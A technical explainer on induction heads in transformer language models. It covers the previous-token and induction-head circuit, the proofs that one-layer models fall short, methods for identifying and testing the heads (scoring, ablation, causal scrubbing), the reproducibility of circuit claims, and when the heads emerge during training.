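*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2. After the single token "N", the model predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability. The second prompt has the form [A][B]…[A], where A is "N" and B is "athan". An induction head raises the logit of B.

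The copying heads in one-layer models attend to tokens that often follow the current one in ordinary text. An induction head instead uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text, so it can complete pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues explain the name by analogy with inductive reasoning: if B followed A before, B will probably follow A again.

### The two heads

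The simplest version of the circuit needs two heads in different layers. Take the text START A B C A, where START is a special token that opens every text. The right prediction is B, and the model reaches it in four steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. From B, it attends to A.
2. The head's OV circuit writes the identity of that token into the residual stream. The vector at B's position now contains "the preceding token was A" as well as B itself.
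3. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, the second A. Its keys read the directions in which the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B's position represents A. The query and this key match, and the head attends to B.
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of B.

The previous-token head has to attend by position, whatever the tokens are. Elhage and colleagues explain how a head can do this when the model represents positions with sine and cosine waves. Moving one token along then rotates the position vector by a fixed angle, and the matrix W_QK can include that rotation.

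If the current token hasn't occurred before, no key matches. The induction head then attends mostly to START and has almost no effect on the prediction.

The token B has almost no effect on where the induction head attends, because the match uses only the token before B. B matters once the OV circuit copies it. Because matching and copying are separate, the same two heads can handle any pair of tokens, and *What Survives the Reset* (2026) notes that no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean.

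The separation also makes attention patterns easy to misread. The induction head attends to B because A comes before it, but its attention pattern shows only the attention to B. Someone who looked at the two heads separately would see that one always attends to the preceding token and the other helps predict the right token, without seeing why the first does this or how the second works.

Larger models contain the same pair of heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) identified a previous-token head in layer 3 of Pythia 1B and an induction head in layer 4. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads, and that the basic building block of these heads is K-composition with a previous-token head.

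### The term that does the matching

Path expansion shows where the match appears in the equations. For a second-layer head, the attention scores expand into a sum of terms of the form

A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W

Here A_q describes how earlier heads moved information on the query side, and A_k does the same for the key side. W is a table with a score for every pair of tokens. The term that makes an induction head is

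Id ⊗ A^h₋₁ ⊗ W

The identity matrix Id means that the query comes from the current token itself. A^h₋₁ is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which shifts the keys along by one position. For a current position i and a candidate position j, the term contributes

score_ij = Σ_k A^h₋₁_jk W(t_i, t_k) ≈ W(t_i, t_j₋₁)

The approximation holds because the previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on position j − 1. The induction head's score for attending to the token at position j therefore depends on the current token and the token at j − 1.

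W has to give a high score when those two tokens are the same and a low score when they differ. In other words, its diagonal entries must be large compared with the rest. If h₁ is the previous-token head and h₂ the induction head, multiplying the weights along the path gives

W = W_Eᵀ W_QK^h₂ W_OV^h₁ W_E

W can't match tokens perfectly, because a perfect matching table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 independent directions, and each of these heads has only 64. So tokens with similar vectors also match to some extent. This may help the model, for instance when a word reappears with a capital letter.

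### A worked example

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The current token is the A at position 5. The match score is 5 at B and 0 at the other four positions.

| Position | Token | Preceding token recorded there | Match score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | START | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | START | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A (current) | C | 0 | 0.007 |

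The attention to B comes from the softmax:

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4) = 148.4 / 152.4 ≈ 0.97

Suppose that copying a token at full attention adds 3 to its logit. The head then adds 0.97 × 3 ≈ 2.9 to the logit of B. If the vocabulary is A, B, C and D and all four start with equal logits, the probability of B rises from 0.25 to

e^2.9 / (e^2.9 + 3) ≈ 0.86

This leaves out the small amounts of attention on the other positions, which would add at most about 0.04 to any other logit. If B does come next, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.15.

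A match score of 5 is enough only because the text is so short. With 1,000 non-matching positions instead of four, the attention to B would drop to 13%, and the score would have to rise to about 10.5 to bring it back to 97%. The score an induction head needs therefore grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

When A has occurred several times, the head divides its attention among the tokens that followed it. If B followed A twice and C followed it once, and all three positions had the same high score, B would get about two thirds of the attention and C one third. These weights would then approximate how often each token has followed A so far.

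The example also shows why gradient-based methods of explaining a prediction can miss the previous-token head. These methods estimate a component's importance from how much a tiny change in it would alter the output. In a softmax, a small change in a score changes the corresponding attention, a, by a(1 − a) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only 0.025 at a = 0.974. Elhage and colleagues warn that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, such a method will assign little importance to the key, and so to the earlier A that determined where the head attended.

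### Why one layer isn't enough

A head in the first layer scores each candidate from that candidate and the current token. The score for B can't depend on what came before B, because no earlier head has recorded that information.

Two short texts make the problem concrete:

- START A B C A, which should continue with B
- START B A C A, which should continue with C

Both texts contain the same tokens and end in A. If we ignore position, a one-layer attention-only model gives each token the same score in both texts, so it produces the same logits. Competition between tokens for attention doesn't change this, because it depends on which tokens are present, not on their order.

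Real models do have information about position, which makes the two texts distinguishable. A one-layer model could in principle use it to solve the task, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that the model would have to grow with the text. If it has h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision, and has to be right on every text of length n, then

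h · m · p = Ω(n)

meaning that the product must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers can do the same job with a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length, with a precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

The proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of k bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she may send only one message, it must contain at least k bits. They could use a one-layer transformer by building this text together:

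e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

Alice fills in the f's with her bits. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros in his other places. The text ends in another question mark, so the correct induction prediction is the bit that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

At the final position, each head outputs a weighted average over all positions. The relative weights on Alice's tokens don't depend on what Bob wrote, so she can summarise her half of the text for each head with one average vector and one total weight, and Bob can compute the rest. Her message needs roughly h · m · p bits, so that product can't be much smaller than k. With two layers, this summary is no longer enough, because a first-layer head can move Bob's question mark onto the bit that follows it.

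The theorem describes how a one-layer model must grow as its input gets longer, and it doesn't rule out induction in one-layer models of ordinary size. For a model with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16-bit precision, the product of the three is about 147,000, far above the 2,048 tokens that the models of Elhage and colleagues can read. The evidence about models of this size comes from training. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task and two-layer ones learned it. Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in a standard one-layer model, although they can form if the architecture is altered to blend each key with the preceding one.

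### The evidence in the two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues first saw the behaviour in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where names such as "Dursley" and "Potters" recur. Each name consists of several tokens. When a name reappeared, certain second-layer heads attended from one of its tokens to the token that had come next at the earlier mention, and raised that token's logit.

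The researchers weighted each head's attention by the size of the vector it would move. A head with nothing to match still has to attend somewhere, often to START, where the value vector is small. Without the weighting, the attention pattern makes START look more important than it is.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that one well-known paragraph is weak evidence. A head that attended to any plausible next word would produce many of the same patterns, since "Dursley" is a likely word in a story about the Dursleys. They therefore tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. In such a text, the only useful clue to the next token is the token that followed the current one in an earlier repeat, and the heads still attended to it. Because random tokens are very unlike the training data, this result suggests that the heads apply a general rule and have not simply memorised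 common pairs.

Both tests show where the heads attend but not how they do it, so the researchers also examined the weights. If the proposed circuit is right, the matching table W has to match each token with itself and the OV circuit has to copy it, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. The researchers plotted every head by how positive its two sets of eigenvalues were, and all the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both are positive.

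The researchers argued that this check was not circular, even though they had picked these heads for their strong K-composition and then tested a matrix built from that same K-composition. They had selected only for the size of the composition, and a large matrix can just as well have negative eigenvalues, which would make the head avoid matching tokens. The selection also gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in the OV circuits.

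### The correction

After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in software they had written to speed up calculations with matrices. It affected one diagram, the one showing which heads compose with which. The software relied on the fact that AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and wrongly applied a similar rule to the Frobenius norm. A small example shows the difference:

A = [0 1; 0 0], B = [1 0; 0 0]

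AB contains only zeros, so its norm is 0, but BA equals A, which has a norm of 1.

For K-composition, the software had moved the induction head's query weights to the other end of the product. The result measured how much the induction head's queries use the same information that the previous-token head moves. Induction heads need this overlap, so the faulty diagram showed induction circuits clearly and hid other kinds of composition.

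The corrected diagram keeps the strong link with the previous-token head and adds several others. Most notably, two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The model was therefore more complex than it appeared in the original paper.

The bug also weakens the answer to the charge of circularity, because it narrowed the candidates more than the researchers realised. The faulty measure selected heads for something close to matching, not just for strong composition of any kind. The positive eigenvalues are still informative, because the measure used a norm, which ignores signs, and would just as readily have selected a head that systematically avoided matches.

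Using several preceding tokens can make an induction head more accurate. Consider "Anna Lee sang, Bruce Lee danced, Anna Lee". A head that matches only "Lee" will divide its attention between "sang" and "danced", while one that also matches the word before "Lee" can pick out "sang". In the framework's notation, the additional term is

A^h₋₁ ⊗ A^h₋₂ ⊗ W

It compares the token before the current one with the token two places before the candidate. Elhage and colleagues had already seen other two-layer models develop a head that attends a little further back, presumably to allow this comparison.

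### A second mechanism in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 also implements induction in another way, which they call pointer arithmetic. It works with the address of the earlier A. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set out both mechanisms step by step. For START A B C A they compare as follows:

| | Using the previous token | Using position |
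|---|---|---|
| First head attends | from B to the A before it | from the second A to the first A |
| First head writes | "preceded by A", at B | "earlier copy at position 2", at the second A |
| Induction head's query | the current token, A | position 2 moved forward by one, which is position 3 |
| Matching key | "preceded by A" | B's own position, 3 |
| Type of composition | K-composition | Q-composition |
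| Token copied | B | B |

The step from position 2 to position 3 is the same rotation that a previous-token head can use. In a simplified model that represents position n as the pair

p_n = (cos ωn, sin ωn)

rotating p₂ by the angle ω gives p₃. The dot product of p₃ with the vector for any position j is cos(ω(3 − j)), which is largest when j = 3. A single wave repeats, so a real model would need several with different values of ω to single out one position in a long text.

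The position-based mechanism needs position vectors in the residual stream, where the first head can copy them. GPT-2 adds them there. The models of Elhage and colleagues add position only when they compute queries and keys, so position can affect where their heads attend, but the heads can't copy it from one token to another. The same is true of rotary position encoding, which is popular in later models.

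GPT-2 also uses ordinary K-composition. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines an example in GPT-2 small, between a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5.

On repeated random tokens, both mechanisms lead the induction head to attend to the same place and copy the same token, so its attention pattern can't distinguish them. Removing other heads could. Removing the previous-token heads should disable the K-composition mechanism but leave the position-based one largely intact, while removing the heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token should do the reverse. Two models can therefore give the same answers on this test even though their circuits rely on different heads.

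### Other routes to the same behaviour

Masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks and can use the text on either side, combine both kinds of composition. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) finds that some of their induction heads use the preceding token and others use the following one. Every blank starts with the same embedding, so the query can't come from the current token. A first-layer head has to supply the query by copying a neighbouring token into the blank. The same head also helps build the key at the position the induction head will copy from.

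The copying in these models is far from perfect. In one representative induction head, the weights gave the copied token the highest logit for only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary. A head can follow the induction rule and still need other components to produce the right answer.

MLPs can also be part of the circuit. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced the circuit in a small transformer that predicts the next state in a sequence from earlier transitions. Information from the first-layer head passed through the first MLP before reaching the second-layer head's queries and keys, rather than reaching them directly as in the standard account. A researcher who measured only the direct connections between heads would have missed this route.

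The two-head circuit is a simplification even in a two-layer attention-only model. The LessWrong post *Some common confusion about induction heads* calls it the best short description of what these heads do, but says the heads also use many other paths whose function is unclear. In larger models, a head that copies repeated random text may rely on a longer chain of components, so researchers have to work out its mechanism separately.

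## How is an induction head identified, and what shows that it matters?

Researchers define induction heads in two ways, and the definitions rest on different evidence. The 2021 framework defined them by their mechanism, the two-head circuit that researchers can read from the weights of a small model. Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour instead, because reading a mechanism from the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. By their definition, an induction head is any head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

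- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current token.
- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

A head that fits the mechanistic definition also fits the behavioural one, but a head can pass the behavioural test through a different mechanism, such as the position-based one in GPT-2. *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns that writers often explain the two-head mechanism and then cite findings about large models, where researchers identified the heads only by their behaviour.

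### Scoring heads on repeated random text

Olsson and colleagues score prefix matching and copying separately. For prefix matching, they repeat 25 random tokens four times after a start token, and average the attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. (Their appendix says "preceded", but their definition makes clear that they mean "followed".) For copying, they measure how much the head's output raises the logit of each token in a random sequence. A head scores 1 if it raises only the logit of the token it attends to, and −1 if it raises only the logits of other tokens.

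Yin and Steinhardt use a single induction score, which covers only prefix matching. They generate 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and repeat them as r′₁ to r′₅₀. The score of head a on this sequence is

S(a, r) = Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), for i = 1 to 50

where a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the attention that the head pays, from the second copy of a token, to the token that followed the first copy. (The token that follows r₅₀ is r′₁.) They divide by the head's total attention, which puts the score between 0 and 1, and average over 1,000 random sequences. A head that always attended to the right token would score 1, while one that spread its attention evenly over the text so far would score about 0.014.

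Neither Olsson and colleagues nor Yin and Steinhardt found a natural boundary between induction heads and other heads. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads by score in each model, which is about 3 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and about 20 of the 1,024 in Pythia 6.9B. A cut-off by rank labels some heads as induction heads even in a model where none scores highly, so comparing two models' scores would reveal more than comparing their lists of heads.

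In small attention-only models, the behavioural scores agree with the models' weights. For each head, Olsson and colleagues combined the matching tables that link it to earlier heads, giving more weight to earlier heads that attend to the previous token. The sum of the combined table's diagonal entries correlated well with the prefix-matching score. They did not provide such a check for larger models with MLPs.

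### What the scores miss

Repeated random text tests cleanly for induction, but it doesn't reliably show what a head does on ordinary text. "Some common confusion about induction heads" suggests that some heads do complicated work on natural text and fall back on induction when nothing else is available. Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the random-text test and also track the corresponding word in a translation of the same sentence, even when the word order differs, an ability that the test score does not reveal.

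The score can also miss heads that depend heavily on context. In a comment under the post, its author describes an experiment on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant part of the text with text from a random document, for one head at a time. Doing this to some heads with low induction scores clearly raised the loss. The author didn't know whether these heads perform induction only on natural text or do something else.

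Some heads have more than one function. In most of the twelve models that Yin and Steinhardt examined, function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task, scored higher on induction than 90 to 95% of all heads, although in seven of the models none of the top 2% of function vector heads were also among the top 2% of induction heads. Removing heads with high induction scores can therefore also impair the model's ability to represent tasks, and an experimenter who ignores this overlap may attribute the result to induction.

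Many heads attend to the first token when their usual function doesn't apply. Olsson and colleagues put a start token before their repeated sequences because, without one, some heads that match prefixes in real text get misleadingly low scores. They forgot to include it in their copying test. In larger models, attention to the first token is so common that it can hide a head's other functions. Xu found a head in Pythia 410M whose strongest pattern was attention to the first token, but removing that head alone halved the model's accuracy on an induction test.

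### A screening procedure with controls

Xu's procedure is meant to find the heads responsible for a behaviour and then test whether they matter. Xu applied it to seven model configurations, from a 51-million-parameter model to OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token.

The first step looks for specialised heads without reference to any task. Xu records a head's output at the same position in many texts and measures how many directions the outputs span:

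PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the outputs' total squared size that lies along direction i. The participation ratio (PR) is 1 if the outputs always point the same way and 4 if they are spread evenly over four directions. A head that attends to the first token regardless of the text has a PR near 1. Xu sums PR − 1 over training, which favours heads whose output has long depended on content.

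The second step measures where each head attends. Xu uses six patterns:

- induction (the token after an earlier copy of the current one)
- previous token
- duplicate token (an earlier copy of the current token)
- first token
- self (the current token)
- local (the tokens two to five places back)

A head's selectivity for a pattern is its attention on the pattern's target positions divided by a baseline for other positions. Each head is classified by the pattern for which its selectivity is highest, if that selectivity exceeds 30. To count as part of the induction circuit, a head needs an induction selectivity of at least 50, while the previous-token circuit requires a previous-token selectivity of at least 100.

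The printed formula uses an even share of attention as the baseline, so in Xu's 256-token texts the ratio could never exceed about 255. Xu reports values up to almost 100 million, so the calculation must have used the head's actual attention to other positions. On that reading, a selectivity of 50 means the target gets about a sixth of the attention. Selectivity also rises very steeply as the target's share nears 100%. A head with 99% of its attention on one target would have a selectivity of about 25,000, and one with 99.99% would have about 2.5 million, although the two would behave almost identically. An auditor who compared raw selectivities could mistake this difference for a dramatic change in behaviour.

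In the third step, Xu sets the outputs of the selected heads to zero, measures the model's accuracy on 2,000 induction prompts made of random tokens, and compares the result with two controls. The first control removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, to check that removing just any heads there wouldn't reduce accuracy as much. The second removes every head in those layers, to show the largest effect that removing heads there could have. Removing the selected heads should reduce accuracy almost as much, even though there are few of them.

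| Model | Heads selected | Accuracy before | Without selected heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The results for Pythia and OLMo fit the claim that a few heads are necessary for induction. In OLMoE, removing random heads did almost three quarters as much damage as removing the induction heads, which Xu attributes to other induction-related heads in the same layers. The models were also bad at the task to begin with. OLMo's accuracy fell from 1.00% to 0.05%, which is a drop from 20 correct answers to 1. Ordinary web text provides better evidence that the heads matter in practice. At positions where the next token had appeared earlier, removing OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random ones.

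Xu also removed the previous-token heads, and induction accuracy fell to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.30% in OLMoE. The two-head mechanism predicts this drop, so the experiment connects the behavioural definition with the mechanistic one in models whose weights are too complicated to interpret directly.

In one control on Pythia 1B, removing a random set of heads unexpectedly raised accuracy from about 4% to 36%. The set was matched to the larger group of heads selected by a lower threshold. With eight more random sets, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%. Xu couldn't find the cause, and recommends using at least five random sets whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect.

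### Why the specialisation measure isn't enough

In a 124-million-parameter model, the first step worked fairly well. Of the six heads it ranked highest, three were induction heads and three were previous-token heads. Removing all six cut accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads cut it to 10.6%.

Ranking heads by participation ratio worked poorly in larger models. The ratio is high for any head whose output varies with the text, and in the 1B models the top of the ranking filled up with general-purpose heads from the first two layers, which aren't responsible for induction. Labelling each head by its strongest pattern doesn't help either, because between 54% and 78% of the heads in these models count as first-token heads. Xu therefore checks every head for the pattern of interest, whatever its rank or strongest pattern.

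In Pythia 410M, the effect on induction accuracy depended heavily on which heads were removed. Removing the six heads ranked highest by the specialisation measure cut accuracy only from 3.7% to 2.1%. Of all 384 heads, 11 had an induction selectivity of at least 50, and removing those 11 reduced accuracy to zero. Only 3 of them were among the 30 heads ranked highest by the specialisation measure.

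The threshold of 50 also came from Pythia 410M, and it doesn't suit every model equally well. In OLMo 1B, two heads with a selectivity above 100 account for almost the whole effect. In Pythia 1B, the circuit includes about six heads, three of which fall below the threshold.

### Testing the explanation by causal scrubbing

Ablation can show that a head matters without showing that the proposed explanation of it is right. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests the explanation itself. An explanation of a circuit implies that some information doesn't affect the circuit's output. For example, if an induction head's keys depend only on the previous-token head, the information those keys receive from other first-layer heads can be replaced with information from a different text without harming the prediction. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the explanation permits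 and checks whether the model still performs as well.

Redwood Research applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in each layer, two of which were induction heads. The researchers selected texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to be useful. The model's loss on these was 0.160. When they gave the induction heads activations from unrelated texts, the loss rose to 0.213. They then scored each explanation by how much of this difference it recovered:

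recovered = (0.213 − loss after the permitted swaps) / (0.213 − 0.160)

A perfect explanation would score 100%. A bad one can raise the loss above 0.213 and score below zero, so the score isn't a true fraction.

Under the simple account, the induction head's values come only from the token it attends to, its queries only from the current token, and its keys only from what the previous-token head wrote about the preceding token. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together, before trying more elaborate accounts.

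| Account | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| Adds the typical effect of the other first-layer heads | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Also treats three heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |

The second account allows for first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token and so alter its vector predictably. The third allows a head to match more than one token, which fits the extra connections in the framework's corrected diagram.

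The last refinement concerns three first-layer heads that often attend to earlier copies of the current token. A first-layer head reads only token embeddings, so attending to another copy of "Democratic" gives the same output as attending to the current "Democratic". The researchers could therefore describe these heads as if they always attended to the current token. They had also tried leaving these heads and the previous-token head untouched, which recovered 91%. They preferred the account that recovered 86% because it makes more specific claims about what the heads do. (Their introduction gives its score as 89%.)

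The simple account's low score didn't surprise the researchers who measured it. They asked some of the researchers behind the induction heads paper to guess the score, and the guesses were roughly right. But 35% is low for the best-understood circuit in language models, especially in a model with only two layers and no MLPs. An auditor who used the simple account to predict how such a model behaves would miss most of what the induction heads contribute.

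### What a circuit claim should show

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field needs agreed standards for such claims. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a small network performs group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

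Their examples of good practice include several tests for a claim that a small circuit performs a task:

- **Sufficiency:** the circuit preserves the behaviour when the rest of the model can't contribute.
- **Necessity:** removing parts of the circuit makes the behaviour worse.
- **Held-out data:** the result holds on inputs that played no part in finding the circuit, including inputs of a different kind.
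- **Null baselines:** the method doesn't find an equally convincing circuit in a model with scrambled weights or labels.
- **Stability:** other random seeds, and other ways of breaking ties during the search, lead to the same circuit.

Xu's evidence meets some of these standards. The ablations test whether the selected heads are necessary, with random heads as a baseline, and they use web text rather than the random tokens Xu used to select the heads. But Xu never ran a model with only the selected heads working, so the experiments don't test whether those heads are sufficient. Causal scrubbing comes closer to testing sufficiency, and the simple account did badly under it.

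Lan and colleagues also built a small auditing tool, in which a language model checks a written explanation for each kind of evidence. They tried it on a toy explanation of a circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. The explanation passed eight checks and failed two, because it gave no evidence from different random seeds and didn't address what would have happened if the search had broken ties differently. The tool checks only the write-up, so a false report of a successful experiment would still pass.

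An imagined medical case shows why an auditor also has to examine the calculations. Researchers claim to have found the components that let a model label patients as urgent, and they measure success by the probability of the word "urgent". Auditors repeat the analysis using the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", and find that some of the supposedly important components have no effect or push the model towards "non-urgent".

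Published circuits don't always meet strict versions of these standards. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned the standards into statistical tests and applied them to several known circuits. In two of them, the researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model, so both circuits were larger than necessary.

### Are circuits unique?

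Many different circuits for the same behaviour can pass every test of sufficiency and necessity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed this with a tiny network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for the researchers to check every candidate circuit. The researchers found many circuits that computed the function perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each.

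The problem also occurs in real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions than replacing the same neurons' activations with those from other inputs.

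The most relevant evidence for induction comes from Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which the model sees A B C D … A B C and must predict D. They kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They found 75 circuits in five Pythia models using an automated search that repeatedly removes the connections that matter least.

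The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found for one frequency band also helped with the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated searches within the same band also gave different circuits that did the same job. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ because the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests correctly distinguished the two mechanisms.

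They also found that a common way of evaluating circuits hides the problem. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

### Would two analysts reach the same conclusion?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts making reasonable choices would describe the same model in the same way. The study tested GPT-2 small on the task of working out who receives something. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success, and took every option from published software. Mahale then applied a fixed rule to turn each resulting circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how many components took part.

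Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these circuits, chosen at random, led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and the second most common to late layers. The median Jaccard overlap between two circuits (the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either) was 4%.

Part of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the rate of disagreement fell to 27%, below the 38% for random circuits, so the searches found something real. But two analysts would still disagree more than a quarter of the time about which layers were responsible.

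Makou and colleagues found that their different circuits did the same job, while Mahale found almost no agreement in function. This may be because Makou and colleagues kept one search method and changed the inputs on a simple copying task, while Mahale changed the method on a more complicated task in a single model. A change of settings alone can produce a new circuit, so an auditor needs to keep every setting the same when comparing two models.

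Fixing the settings doesn't remove all the variation in circuit searches. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated searches on resampled data and found an average overlap of only 0.56, with less stable results in larger models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduced a search method that finds more consistent circuits without making them less faithful to the model. It also found that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits, so analysts should search for each template's circuit separately. In image recognition, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reached an average overlap of 0.97 across 40 random seeds by combining results from 1,000 randomly reduced datasets or networks (deletion masks) per run. The seeds affected only the search, so every run used the same network.

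Induction scores avoid much of this trouble because they measure every head in the same way and involve no search. Xu measured the heads of a 124-million-parameter model before and after further training on a different text collection. The same five heads had an induction selectivity of at least 50 both times, and their selectivities barely changed. Both collections were English web text and the further training was short, so a larger change in the training data might have had more effect.

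Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from scratch six times, changing only the random seed, on children's stories mixed with prompts that asked for a code word given earlier. All six models learned to retrieve the word, but the procedure picked out different heads in each. It selected four heads in the first layer of one model and four in the last two layers of another.

The selection may also have missed important heads. Removing the second model's own four heads cut its accuracy from 53% to 27%, but removing the first-layer heads with the same numbers as those in the first model cut it to 25%. Xu concludes that both models use these first-layer heads. But head numbers are arbitrary in separately trained models, and Xu reports no test of other first-layer heads in the second model, so the whole layer may be important there. An auditor has to identify the heads again in a model trained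 separately, but can track a particular head through further training of the same model.

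## When and why do induction heads appear during training?

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can score the heads in each checkpoint to see when induction heads form and what else changes at the same time. Olsson and colleagues did this for 34 transformers and found that induction heads form suddenly, in what they called a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

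### The phase change

In the larger models, the change happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, 1–2% of the way through training. The scores of some heads rose sharply, and the token-loss difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm). A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. After the change, the difference stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it was much the same in models of very different sizes.

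The change was large enough to appear as a small bump in the overall loss curve. Loss normally falls fast at first and then more and more slowly, and the bump was the only point in training where the curve broke that pattern. The one-layer model had no bump, no induction heads and little improvement in its token-loss difference.

The models' predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name reappeared. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

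Still, two things that happen together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that could explain the timing, and some small models trained on different text went through the same change. But all the other models had read the same text in the same order. Another mechanism could also have formed in the same period.

### The smeared-key experiment

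Removing an induction head from a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that stage, but not that the circuit's formation caused in-context learning to develop, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, and checked whether in-context learning appeared earlier too.

They replaced each key with a blend of itself and the key before it:

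k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Each head learns a number α, which the function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. In the text START A B C A, a head with σ(α) close to 0 gives B almost the same key that A would normally have. The query from the second A then matches the key at B, and the head can copy B. The blending replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction.

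If induction heads cause in-context learning to improve, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier than usual. As predicted, in-context learning developed in the one-layer model, where it had been almost absent, and arrived sooner in models with two or more layers.

This is better evidence than the original coincidence, because the researchers changed one thing and saw the other change too. The evidence is weaker for large models, where the alteration made less difference. It also concerns how the ability first arises, and a model may rely on other mechanisms by the end of training. For instance, Yin and Steinhardt found that some induction heads later become function vector heads.

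### Predicting when the heads will form

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens isn't universal. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with many different settings and added published Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. They found that two settings largely determine when induction scores start to rise: the number of text sequences the model processes before each update of its weights (B), and the number of tokens in each sequence (C). The fitted formula is

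updates needed ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the formula predicts that induction heads appear after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 such sequences, it predicts about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. Larger batches therefore make the heads appear after fewer updates but more tokens. The predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

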